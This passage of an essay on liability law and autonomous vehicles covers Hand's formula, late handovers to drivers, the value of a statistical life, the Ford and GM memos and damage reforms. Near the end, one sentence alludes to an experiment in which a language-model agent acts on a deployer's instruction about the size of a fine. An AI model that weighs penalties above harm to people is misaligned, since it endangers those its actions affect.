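A car could also apply Hand's formula directly, weighing the burden of a precaution against the expected loss, as Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*. They argue that fixed limits like those in IEEE 2846 are rigid and fail to account for uncertainty. Under their method, experts would build a library of reasonable behaviour for different situations, and software would use it to judge what a car did.

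In the paper's example, a ball rolls into the road, a child runs after it, and the car doesn't stop. The paper takes its values for deaths and injuries from the National Safety Council's estimates of economic cost.

| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of stopping | $28,000 | $1,878,000 |
| Chance of killing the child | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of a serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Expected loss | $1,162,965 | $868,190 |
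| Should the car have stopped? | Yes | No |

Stopping on the highway costs so much because the vehicle behind would hit the car and might kill its passengers. But the burden is slightly more than the $1,869,000 listed for a death in the table of costs, which implies that a passenger would almost certainly die. If the chance of a death were 20%, the burden would be about $380,000 and the car should have stopped. The verdict therefore depends on a prediction of how likely a death is, which a company's lawyers and a victim's lawyers would dispute.

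Hand's formula avoids the main weakness of RSS, because a car using it would hit the empty van. But it is much harder to check, because every input is an estimate. Kraus and colleagues present the method as a research agenda rather than a finished system, and acknowledge that researchers have no agreed set of correct answers to test it against.

They suggest taking the loss figures from insurance or legal payouts, which would build the errors in damages into the definition of care. Suppose a precaution costs $30,000 and removes a 1% chance of a death. At $14.2 million per death, it is worth $142,000, so a careful company would take it. If the table instead contains the $2 million that the deployer in the earlier example expected to pay, the precaution is worth only $20,000. The company could then skip the precaution, and the software would certify that the company had been careful.

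The burden has a similar problem because Kraus and colleagues calculate it partly from the car's own rewards. A company could make stopping look more burdensome by heavily penalising delay in the car's objective. They do say that the burden and the loss need a common scale, and an independent body could set one.

### Handing over late

A car that drives itself only part of the time can also shift the blame to its driver. Suppose it detects an obstacle and can either keep control and brake, with a 10% chance of a $1 million injury, or sound an alarm and hand control to a distracted driver one second before impact, which raises the chance to 50%. The company expects to pay $100,000 if the car keeps control. Handing over raises the expected harm to $500,000, but the company pays nothing if a court puts all the blame on the driver, and it still expects to pay less than $100,000 as long as its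 share of the blame is below 20%.

The Miami jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame, although the driver was supposed to be in charge of the car. The driver, George McGee, was going about 62 mph and had bent down to look for his dropped phone, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla blamed a distracted driver, as Fortune (2025) reports, and argued that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. But the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped enable his inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

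The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case then went to a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists it as pending. In July, the Chamber and other business groups urged the court to overturn the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia did the same, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the verdict stands, the three states want the punitive damages cut from $200 million to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

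The case shows that a company can't count on escaping liability by making a human responsible. It isn't an example of a late handover, and it doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid liability. Courts often dismiss suits over Tesla crashes, and the company settles others, so its average share of the blame may be much lower than 33%.

Suppose only one victim in ten won a verdict like the one in Miami and the rest got nothing. The company in the example would then expect to pay $16,500 in compensation after a late handover. Adding punitive damages in the same proportion as in Miami would bring the total to about $94,000, or $66,000 with the cut that the states want. All three figures are below the $100,000 the company would expect to pay if the car kept control.

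With a robotaxi that has nobody at the wheel, the deployer has less scope to avoid liability by having the car hand over control. The car could pass control to a remote operator, but the operator would normally work for the deployer or its contractor, so the deployer would probably still be liable for the crash.

### Stopping in the way

When a car's software is unsure what to do, stopping is often the safest choice for the car and the people near it. But a stopped car can block an ambulance whose patient may be a mile away. If she dies, her family would have to prove that the delay caused her death, which could be very difficult, so the company's expected payment may be close to zero. Kraus and colleagues describe a related flaw in cost-minimising systems, which may do nothing because standing still carries no penalty.

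There is no public evidence that a company makes its cars stop to avoid liability. Software faults and ordinary caution could explain the stops. Some cars have also made the opposite mistake. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

California's SB 1246 allows fines of up to $10,000 when an autonomous vehicle blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Requirements for remote drivers and local support staff take effect in 2028. Previously, companies had no duty to send anyone when their cars caused an obstruction, according to Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026). The bill set out to make them provide an on-site contact, warn local authorities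 of systemwide failures and ensure that someone can disable a car when responders ask. SEIU California, a union, sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

The fine is small compared with the harm an obstruction can do. If a stalled car adds one percentage point to a patient's risk of death, the expected harm is $142,000, or 14 times the maximum fine. The 30-minute limit also creates a new threshold. A company whose car blocks an ambulance for 25 minutes pays no fine under this provision, even though a few minutes can decide whether someone survives a cardiac arrest. The duties to send help and to let responders disable the car will probably protect patients more than the fine does, because they can shorten the delay.

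## Would the government's value of a life give better weights?

A deployer that doesn't want to rank harms by what courts award could instead base its harm weights on the value of a statistical life, which American agencies use to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. These weights would stop a system from choosing a death over a severe injury because the death would cost less in damages. But a company that adopts them may pay more in damages, and the history of the car industry suggests that jurors could punish it for writing them down.

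### From $910 to $9.1 million

Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar but safer jobs. Economists compare wages across many jobs, adjust for other differences in the workers and the work, and estimate how much of the pay is for the risk of dying.

In Viscusi's example, each worker receives an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death. In a group of 10,000 such workers, about one will die each year, and together they receive 10,000 × $910, or $9.1 million, which is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL describes the rate at which workers trade money for small changes in risk, not a sum for which any of them has agreed to die.

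The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012 and has since raised the figure to keep up with prices and real incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the department's truck and bus regulator, values injuries as fractions of the VSL. The fractions below come from its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), and the last column multiplies them by $14.2 million.

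| Severity | Fraction of the VSL | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |

The fractions reflect lost health and quality of life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost productivity and other economic costs separately, so the $8.4 million in the earlier examples is too low for an injury that needs a lifetime of care. Adding the $4.1 million of care from the paralysis example brings the total to $12.5 million, or 0.88 times the value of a death instead of 0.59. That doesn't change the right choice in the two-manoeuvre example, but a deployer that used the fractions without adding the cost of care would accept too many paralysing injuries in closer cases.

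There is no good current average for what American companies pay after a fatal road accident, but malpractice payments for diagnostic errors averaged about $390,000 for a death and $809,000 for the most severe injuries. These are under 3% of the official value of a death and under 10% of the value of a critical injury, although the payments are in older dollars. With those averages, a system that minimised payments would make the wrong choice whenever the risk of death was between 0.59 and 2.1 times the risk of the injury. Some awards, such as the one to Naibel Benavides Leon's parents, are far above the VSL, but a deployer that plans by averages will give them little weight.

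### What the official values would correct

A car that used these values as its harm weights would brake in the two-manoeuvre example. The weights would also remove most of the differences between victims that damages create. The retired nurse would count as much as the engineer, and a passenger who had accepted a $100 limit would count as much as a pedestrian. In the two-district example, the company would slow its cars in both districts, because an injury would have the same value in each. A limit on total liability would have no effect, because the hundredth death in a disaster would add as much to the score as the first.

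However, changing the weights doesn't change what the company would owe for each outcome. Its expected payments are still twice as high for braking as for swerving, so a company that only wants to save money has no reason to adopt the official values. Even if it put them in the car's planner, it could still release whichever version of the software led to the cheapest claims. Courts could remove this conflict by basing awards on the VSL, but a deployer can't change the law of damages by itself.

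### What one average leaves out

The Department of Transportation uses the same figure for the death of an eight-year-old child and the death of an 88-year-old man. A car with these weights would treat a 1% risk of killing the child as equal to a 1% risk of killing the man. Many people would want the car to protect the child, and others would object to any ranking by age. A critical injury likewise gets the same fraction of that figure whether the victim lives with it for five years or fifty.

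The VSL also depends on income, since richer people will pay more for safety. Viscusi cites estimates of $20 million or more for some workers. Agencies use one average for everybody, which avoids giving rich Americans extra protection, but the average rises as the country gets richer. A robotaxi company that used each country's own figure would therefore accept more risk to people in poor countries.

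Another problem is that the figure comes from workers who chose their jobs and were paid for the risk, while a pedestrian hasn't chosen the risk and isn't paid for it. Viscusi points out that people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs. But a risk that a company imposes on everyone also falls on the people who mind it most.

People also seem to demand much more to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an old one. In a study that Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay $1.04 more for a bottle of insecticide that cut the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When offered a bottle that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Per unit of risk, that discount is about 14 times what shoppers would pay for the safer bottle. Viscusi would keep the ordinary VSL unless someone shows that this reaction is more than exaggerated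 fear. If it does reflect a real loss, a car should need a stronger reason to endanger a bystander than to leave someone in danger.

The VSL doesn't settle who may be put at risk for whom. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 2% risk of killing its passenger, or swerve, with a 1.9% risk of killing a cyclist who is riding lawfully in the next lane. Under the official weights, the car swerves because the expected cost is $14,200 lower. Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who wants cars to avoid involving anyone else, would object. Changing the value of a death wouldn't address his objection, because the same value applies to the passenger and the cyclist, so engineers would have to add a separate rule.

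The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from tiny risks. Engineers set the weights long before they know who will step into the road, when each resident's share of the risk is also tiny. This weakens the common objection that the VSL doesn't fit emergencies, which can expose one person to a large risk.

### Two changes of policy

The official values also depend on who is in office. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products such as window blinds and chests of drawers, issued guidance that set the value for a child at about $26 million, twice the value for an adult. The commissioners approved the guidance by three votes to two.

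Children have no wages to study, so the CPSC relied on surveys, most of which found that people would pay more to reduce a child's risk than an adult's. It also argued in its guidance (Federal Register, 2024) that society already shows this preference by spending heavily on child safety. Commissioner Trumka treated the vote as a matter of values, telling opponents in industry in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value* that "your values are not my values".

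On February 24, 2026, the CPSC withdrew the guidance and returned to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the CPSC objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, two of them outside the United States. The surveys asked about illnesses such as cancer, not dangerous products, and some of the differences between children and adults weren't statistically significant. The CPSC also thought it arbitrary for someone's value to halve on their eighteenth birthday, and worried that courts might strike down safety rules that relied on the higher figure.

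The complaint about thin evidence is fair, but weak evidence that children's safety is worth twice as much as adults' doesn't show that the two are worth the same. Equal values are partly a convention. In its press release, CPSC (2026) called the old policy "double-counting the lives of children", which is misleading because the agency had counted each child once, at a higher value. Politics has also affected how agencies value older people's lives. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a lower value for people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, and agencies stopped doing this after an outcry.

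A robotaxi that followed the 2024 guidance would have accepted almost a 2% risk of killing an adult to avoid a 1% risk of killing a child. Under the 2026 policy, it would accept less than 1%.

In January 2026, the EPA announced in its economic analysis of a rule for gas turbines that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in the modelling (EPA, 2026). It will still count the tonnes of pollution. *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (Jacobo, 2026) reports that the old calculations included avoided premature deaths and asthma attacks. The EPA acknowledges that such benefits made up most or all of the monetary benefits of many air rules.

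The EPA's reason is that its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the economic research institute Resources for the Future, replies that the methods were peer-reviewed and that the agency had used them for decades. Uncertainty seems like a reason to give a wide range. The turbine analysis still puts industry's net savings at $34 million to $87 million, using a 3% discount rate, but gives no dollar value for health effects.

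The EPA left certain deaths out of the sum rather than lowering the value of a life. A deployer could make the same omission without meaning to. The risk to a patient whose ambulance gets stuck behind a stalled robotaxi is hard to estimate, so engineers might leave it out of the objective, which would give it a weight of zero.

### Two memos from 1973

Carmakers once wrote down what they thought a life was worth. The best-known example is a Ford memo about preventing fires, which Viscusi reproduces.

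| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Vehicles to change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits came to $49.6 million, so the change looked far too expensive.

Ford's memo was about fires after rollovers, and Ford wrote it because the government was considering a new safety rule. The 12.5 million vehicles it covered included light trucks, so it can't have been about the Pinto alone, though the popular story is that Ford let Pinto drivers burn to save $11 a car. The famous Pinto lawsuit concerned a 1972 rear-end collision that killed the driver and badly burned Richard Grimshaw, who was thirteen. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court cut to $3.5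 million.

Viscusi writes that Ford took the $200,000 from typical court awards for a death, while other accounts trace it to an NHTSA estimate. Either way, the figure was mostly lost income. With Ford's other numbers unchanged, the modification would have been worth making if Ford had valued each death at about $690,000.

Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, wrote a similar memo, also in 1973. He valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that a human death is "really beyond value, subjectively".

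The memo resurfaced after a drunk driver hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The car caught fire, severely burning Anderson, her four children and a family friend. Their lawyers argued that moving the fuel tank would have removed the danger for $8.59 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the six victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror said of the company. The judge soon reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

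Viscusi replies that GM's real mistake was to use too low a value for a life. At $7 million a death, he calculates, preventing the fires was worth $77 a car. However, he compares a value in year-2000 dollars with a memo from 1973. In 1973 prices, $7 million is about $1.8 million. GM's figure was therefore too low by a factor of nine, not the thirty-five he gives, and the safer design was worth about $20 a car. That is still more than twice $8.59, so the adjusted value would have reversed GM's conclusion, and it would have reversed the conclusion of Ford's memo too.

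The companies may instead have learned not to weigh deaths against costs at all. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars whose ignition switches could turn off while the car was moving and disable the airbags. Viscusi found no sign in the published investigations that GM had ever weighed the deaths against the cost of a recall. A company memo told staff to avoid terms such as "defect", "safety" and "you're toast". GM had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, which is less than the $118 million value of the thirteen deaths it first acknowledged, at the VSL of the time.

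Viscusi suspects that GM avoided analysing safety because it feared lawsuits, but he concedes that nobody has shown this. GM may instead have kept quiet because it didn't want to pay for a recall. Lawsuits over old memos can't fully explain why GM failed to fix a known defect.

### A higher value and a bigger penalty

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how jurors react to such analyses by giving almost 500 people eligible for jury service a case about a fatal car defect. In the main version, the company could have prevented ten deaths by changing the electrical system for $400 a car, or $40 million in total, which is $4 million per life saved. The courts had already awarded the families $800,000 in compensation per death, and the participants decided whether to add punitive damages. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done.

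He later tested two more accounts on 206 people. These are the results as Viscusi reports them in his 2015 article:

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000, as the courts did | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, but the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
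| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the government's value faced the largest penalty, although by that value it was right to reject a change that cost $4 million per life saved. Viscusi thinks its figure served as an anchor, a number that pulls people's later estimates towards it. Jurors who wanted to teach the company a lesson had to award more than the sum it already put on a life. In both cases the awards were roughly three to four times the company's figure, which fits this explanation. If a company used $14.2 million, the same multiples would give awards of $47 million to $62 million, but nobody has tested whether the multiples hold.

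Viscusi's summaries differ on whether analyses made punitive damages more common. In the working paper's abstract, he reports that they did, but in the published abstract he reports only that sound analyses didn't make punitive damages less likely. He reports in both that the awards were larger.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts Viscusi's results but questions his explanation. Viscusi blames hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an accident was after it has happened. Showing that bias requires comparing people who know about the accident with people who don't, and all of Viscusi's participants knew. MacCoun suggests that they may simply have disagreed with the company's values. Someone can understand a cost-benefit analysis and still think it wrong to let people die to save $400 a car.

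That matters for the remedy, because better information can correct a mistake but won't necessarily change a moral view. MacCoun also doubts that judges would do much better than jurors, since at least two studies have found hindsight bias in professional judges.

Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999) criticised an earlier study by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie about a railway accident. Some of its points also apply to the car experiment. Participants answered alone, whereas real jurors discuss the case and may correct each other. Lempert also argues that punitive damages exist mainly to punish immoral conduct, so an award isn't a mistake just because it exceeds what deterrence requires. Learning from an accident can also be reasonable. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, people had good reason to think a cold-weather launch was riskier than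 they had previously believed.

Exxon helped pay for the railway study while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Lempert warns that a company can distort a debate by choosing which studies to fund, though he doesn't accuse the researchers of bias.

The car experiment is decent evidence that writing down a higher value of life won't protect a company, but weak evidence of how much a real jury would award. The company in the experiment also refused to pay for safety, which makes it less sympathetic than a robotaxi that brakes to avoid a greater risk of killing someone. But in a lawsuit over an escalator's stop button, the federal judge Frank Easterbrook observed that jurors see the person the button injured and not the people it protects. A jury would likewise see the pedestrian whom the braking paralysed, but not the death that swerving might have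 caused.

### What a victim's lawyers could find

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, through a process called discovery. A company that expects a claim must preserve the records that bear on it. A judge can keep trade secrets from the public while letting the victim's experts examine them.

GM could discourage its staff from writing about safety, but a robotaxi company can't build a car that chooses between paths without some record of how it chooses. Lawyers could ask for the objective and its earlier versions, the training examples, and the test results managers relied on when they released the software. The earlier versions might be the most damaging. If engineers had cut the weight for hitting a pedestrian by four-fifths a month before the crash, the company would have to explain why.

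A company that doesn't want any document to put a price on death might use one penalty for every collision with a person, like the single pedestrian entry in Google's patent. But the car would then give a death and a bruise the same weight. Given a choice between a 1% risk of killing someone and a 2% risk of a minor injury, it would choose the 1% risk of killing because that collision is less likely. By the official values, the expected cost to society of that choice is $142,000, compared with about $850 for the other.

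The company could also train the car on recordings of human drivers and never state a weight. An expert with access to the software could still try to infer the weights from the car's behaviour in simulations. The company would therefore hide less by not writing down a table than GM did by staying silent.

A language-model agent's records may be easier to read. If a deployer's instructions mention the size of a fine, as in the toner-cartridge experiment, a lawyer can quote that instruction to the jury and show what the agent did next.

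### Protecting a sound analysis

Viscusi wants the law to protect companies that analyse risks properly. Suppose a company followed the government's procedures, used the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL) and found that a safety feature wasn't worth its cost. The company could present the analysis in its own defence, but the victim's lawyers couldn't introduce it separately. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out anyway, the company would get no protection. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the department for approval, and an approved design would be a defence against a negligence claim.

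He would restrict the evidence instead of explaining it better to jurors because Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors couldn't or wouldn't follow instructions meant to produce efficient awards. But if MacCoun is right that jurors object to the trade-off itself, the proposal would withhold evidence they consider morally relevant.

The proposal also has a practical problem, because it fixes the value of a life but lets the company estimate how many lives are at stake. Suppose a sensor for a whole fleet costs $20 million and would prevent two deaths, valued at $28.4 million in total. A company that predicted only one death would value the sensor at $14.2 million, leave it out and keep its legal protection. A regulator could check the prediction if companies had to file it in advance, but Viscusi himself says that safety agencies lack the resources to monitor products closely.

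Legislators could adapt the idea to harm weights by protecting a table of weights that a deployer had filed before releasing the software. The table would have to use the official values for everyone, add the cost of care for injuries and match the weights the cars used. A table copied from average settlements would get no protection. A victim's lawyers could still argue that the car had misjudged the risks.

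## How large should damages be?

At a minimum, a deployer should never pay less for a worse harm than for a milder one. Legislators can apply this test without deciding what a life is worth. They only have to agree, for example, that killing a pedestrian is worse than breaking her leg. New York's law fails the test, because a deployer can owe little more than funeral expenses for killing a single, childless woman, and can easily owe more for badly breaking her leg.

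Damages can pass the test and still reward the wrong choice. Under the $100 million limit per event, a billion-dollar disaster never costs the company less than a smaller accident, but the company preferred the update with the greater expected harm. The test compares harms that are certain to happen, while an autonomous system chooses between risks. A deployer that minimises its payments will rank risks correctly only if the ratio of payment to harm is the same for every harm. For the deployer to spend the right amount on safety as well, that ratio generally has to be one.

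### The two manoeuvres again

In the two-manoeuvre example, swerving carries a 2% chance of a death and braking in lane carries a 1% chance of a critical injury. A death costs society $14.2 million and a critical injury costs $8.4 million. The first row of the table shows the deployer's original payments for the death and the injury, in that order. The last column gives the range of q_D/q_I, the risk of death divided by the risk of injury, in which the car makes the wrong choice.

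| Expected payments | Swerve | Brake in lane | Car's choice | Wrong when q_D/q_I is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million and $8 million | $40,000 | $80,000 | Swerve | 0.59 to 4 |
| Both tripled | $120,000 | $240,000 | Swerve | 0.59 to 4 |
| Death raised to $8 million | $160,000 | $80,000 | Brake | 0.59 to 1 |
| Both equal to social cost | $284,000 | $84,000 | Brake | Never |

Tripling both payments gives the company more reason to buy sensors and slow its cars, but it doesn't change which manoeuvre is cheaper. A campaign for higher damages in general could therefore succeed without correcting the reversal.

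Raising the payment for a death to $8 million passes the minimum test and corrects this case, but much smaller errors remain. If swerving carried a 0.8% chance of a death instead of 2%, the company would expect to pay $64,000 for swerving and $80,000 for braking, so the car would swerve. Society's expected loss would then be $113,600 instead of $84,000. With a 1% risk of injury, the most that a wrong choice can cost society falls from $484,000 to $58,000.

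Raising only the death payment to $14.2 million would almost eliminate the error for this injury but create a new one for paralysis, which costs society about $12.5 million, including lifetime care. If the company still expected to pay $8 million for paralysis, its car would wrongly choose the risk of paralysis over the risk of death whenever q_D/q_I was between 0.56 and 0.88. Awards for the worst injuries may therefore have to rise along with awards for deaths.

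### Paying for the life itself

Most courts leave the victim's own loss of life out of the award. Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, found only five states that let juries award anything for it. The legal scholar Michael Pressman thinks the omission may be defensible if damages are meant only to redress a past wrong, since nobody can compensate the dead. But he argues that without this loss, damages do too little to deter activities that kill people.

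Posner and Sunstein proposed that courts start from the value of a statistical life (VSL) that government agencies use, which was about $6 million at the time. Courts would then add an amount for the survivors' grief and lost support, which Posner and Sunstein guessed would often come to several hundred thousand dollars per dependant. In a sample of cases from 2001, the median award for a death was $961,000 and the mean was about $3.8 million. They expected their proposal to at least double the average.

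Damages would increase most for people who earn little. In a Mississippi case that Posner and Sunstein discuss, a jury awarded $300,000 for the death of a 75-year-old man. The defendant wanted to pay $66,311 for the man's lost income, plus a few thousand dollars in expenses. The court upheld the jury's figure because Mississippi then allowed damages for lost enjoyment of life. Posner and Sunstein would have favoured an award of a few million dollars.

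They would also let courts adjust the VSL for each victim's wealth, life expectancy and attitude to risk. Adjusting for wealth would be a mistake for a robotaxi fleet. If courts used $20 million for a rich pedestrian and $10 million for a poor one, a company that minimised its payments would accept twice as much risk of death in a poor district as in a rich one.

Posner and Sunstein acknowledge that the economic case for placing lower values on poor people's lives works best when the people protected also pay for the protection, but pedestrians don't pay for a robotaxi's caution. In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein (2023) lists other arguments people make for a uniform value, including that it respects the equality of persons and takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich.

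### Working back from the care the law requires

*Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (Cooter, 2003) starts from what people spend to reduce risk, because a court can't sensibly ask what sum would make parents indifferent to the death of their child. Parents do decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk to their children, and society has norms about how much is reasonable.

Cooter turns Learned Hand's formula round. He takes a precaution that most people agree is only just worth its cost, then divides its burden, B, by the reduction it brings in the probability of harm, p. The result is the loss, L:

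L = B/p

If a reasonable person would spend at most $100 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the award is $100 ÷ 1/10,000, or $1 million. If the accepted figure were $1,420, the award would be $14.2 million.

This keeps damages in line with the standard of care. In Porat's example, damages were so low that carelessness cost less than the precaution. Under Cooter's rule, a company that skips a precaution at the limit of what the law requires expects to pay p × L, which equals B, the money it saved. It gains nothing by skipping that precaution, and it loses money by skipping any cheaper one that reduces risk by the same amount.

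The main difficulty is choosing the precaution. Cooter cites Viscusi's finding that federal safety rules cost from $100,000 per life saved, for a rule on space heaters, to $72 billion, for a rule on formaldehyde. A victim's lawyer would cite the strict rules, and the company's lawyer would cite the lax ones. Cooter would use only precautions that survive criticism after correcting for people's mistakes about risk, but that still leaves much to dispute. A legislature could settle the dispute by choosing one figure, and the award would then be much like one based on the value of a statistical life (VSL). Cooter prefers fairly uniform awards.

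He also gives some evidence of how far awards would have to rise. In 28 motor vehicle death cases from 1996 that families won, the median award was $927,125 and the mean was $2.1 million. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so the median is worth about $1.9 million today. That is close to the invented $2 million in the two-manoeuvre example, although 28 cases are too few to rely on.

### A minimum for every death

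Legislators who can't agree on a full value for a life could still set a minimum award. In the example, the company's expected payment for a death would have to be at least $8 million to pass the test. If only four families in five collect, as in an earlier example, the minimum award would have to be $10 million.

The fund that compensated families after the attacks of September 11, 2001 used a much lower minimum. It set noneconomic loss at $250,000 per victim, plus $100,000 for a surviving spouse and for each surviving child, then added lost earnings. Payments ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, while awards for a death in one of Posner and Sunstein's collections of court cases ranged from nothing to $50 million. A fixed component can make awards more predictable, though the fund also discouraged very high payments.

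Fixed sums tend to go out of date, as the $250,000 vaccine payment has since 1986. Legislators could avoid this by tying the minimum to awards for injuries, so that damages for killing someone were always at least as high as damages for paralysing the same person. For the woman of thirty, the court would estimate the damages she would have received if she had survived with paralysis, including the cost of her care. This would require more expert evidence, and some people would find it strange to pay for nursing she will never receive, but the award would always meet the minimum test.

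A stronger objection is that if surgeons owed $10 million whenever their carelessness killed a patient with only months to live, hospitals might turn away the sickest patients. A robotaxi company can't keep frail people off the pavement, so legislators could apply the minimum to deployers but not to doctors.

### Tables that ignore race and sex

If two children suffer the same injury, the deployer should owe the same for both unless their real needs differ. Earnings tables that ignore race and sex would bring courts closer to this. In Avraham's example, using the white boy's 39.9 working years for the Black girl would add $302,500 to her award before discounting and remove the bus company's reason to send her the worse driver.

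Legislators should be more careful about neutral life expectancy tables. In the 2008 figures, a white girl could expect to live 4.8 years longer than a white boy, so a court that used their average to pay for care at $150,000 a year would leave the typical girl $360,000 short. Paying for care each year until the victim dies would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to predict how long she will live.

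Neutral tables don't remove differences in damages that come from adults' own wages. A surgeon's crushed hand would still cost more than a cleaner's, and a fleet operator would still owe less for the same injury in a poor district. Basing awards on a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL) removes more of the difference between awards for deaths, because lost earnings make up a smaller part of the total.

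### Limits per victim

A legislature that insists on a limit can apply it to each victim instead of each event. Suppose the disaster in option A of the earlier example would cause $10 million of harm to each of 100 people, and the accident in option B would cause the same harm to each of five people. With a limit of $2 million per victim, the company would expect to pay $200,000 for option A and $100,000 for option B. It would correctly choose option B, instead of option A as it did under the $100 million limit per event, even though it would pay for only a fifth of the harm.

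However, a limit per victim distorts choices between severe and moderate injuries. With a $2 million limit, killing someone would cost no more than causing a $2 million injury. The people who need the most care would also lose the most from the limit. To avoid these problems, the limit would have to be higher than almost any individual loss, perhaps $20 million, and would then mainly stop extreme awards.

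Insurers may object that they can't calculate their maximum payout without a limit on total damages. They could still sell a policy with a fixed maximum, which would leave the company liable for the rest, up to what it owns. A limit per victim therefore works best alongside a requirement for substantial assets or insurance.

### Multiplying awards when claims are rare

Polinsky and Shavell would increase damages to make up for cases in which injurers escape liability. In the robotaxi example, four families in five collect an average of $2.5 million, so multiplying the award by 1.25 brings the expected payment to $2.5 million. That is far below the payment for the injury, so the car still swerves. The multiplier corrects for missing claims but not for losses that the award leaves out. Bringing the expected payment up to $14.2 million would require awarding $17.75 million to each family that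 collected.

The same multiplier won't suit every harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, describes a firm with a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would cause $6 million of harm. The firm could change its operations so that it instead had a 1% chance of a $5 million leak, which would save society $10,000 in expectation. If the firm would have a 25% chance of having to pay after either leak, the change reduces its expected damages by only $2,500. Multiplying damages by four raises the firm's expected saving to the full $10,000.

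But Craswell points out that courts are usually more likely to punish worse conduct. If the firm had a 40% chance of paying for the larger leak and a 25% chance of paying for the smaller one, the change would save it $11,500 without any multiplier. Multiplying all damages by four would raise the saving to $46,000, far more than the change is worth. Craswell concludes that multipliers are almost never necessary, because other combinations of penalties and legal standards can also deter the right amount of harm. To follow the traditional rule, a court would have to estimate the chance that the defendant escapes liability separately in each case, and few legal systems try to do this.

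His argument is weaker where the worst harms are the least likely to lead to a claim. If only one family in fifty could prove that a stalled robotaxi caused a patient's death, multiplying the award by fifty would bring it to $710 million, which American courts would almost certainly reduce. A fine for every blocked ambulance would work better, because a city can easily record the obstruction even when nobody can prove that it killed the patient.

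### Do survivors need this much money?

Viscusi opposes using the VSL to set compensation because it would give families more insurance than they would choose to buy. A company that pays VSL-based awards will pass on some of the cost in its fares, so its passengers will be buying a kind of life insurance. Few parents would pay a higher fare to receive $14.2 million if their child died. Cooter accepts this point, and he thinks many parents would sell that claim in advance and spend the money on their living children, if the law allowed it.

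Arlen gives several reasons to think the problem is smaller than it looks. Legal fees take part of the award. People sometimes insure against nonfinancial losses, for example by buying cover against uninsured drivers. And if a negligence rule works perfectly, companies take enough care to owe nothing, so high awards deter carelessness without overpaying anybody. Still, a family that won $14.2 million and paid a third to its lawyer would keep about $9.5 million, usually far more than the victim would have earned for them. Arlen agrees that awards based on the VSL would generally exceed the amount of insurance that people want, even after costs.

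Posner and Sunstein suggest that life insurers could take over the claims. An insurer that expected to collect $14.2 million from a company that killed a policyholder could charge policyholders less. People would then benefit while they were alive, but only if they had life insurance.

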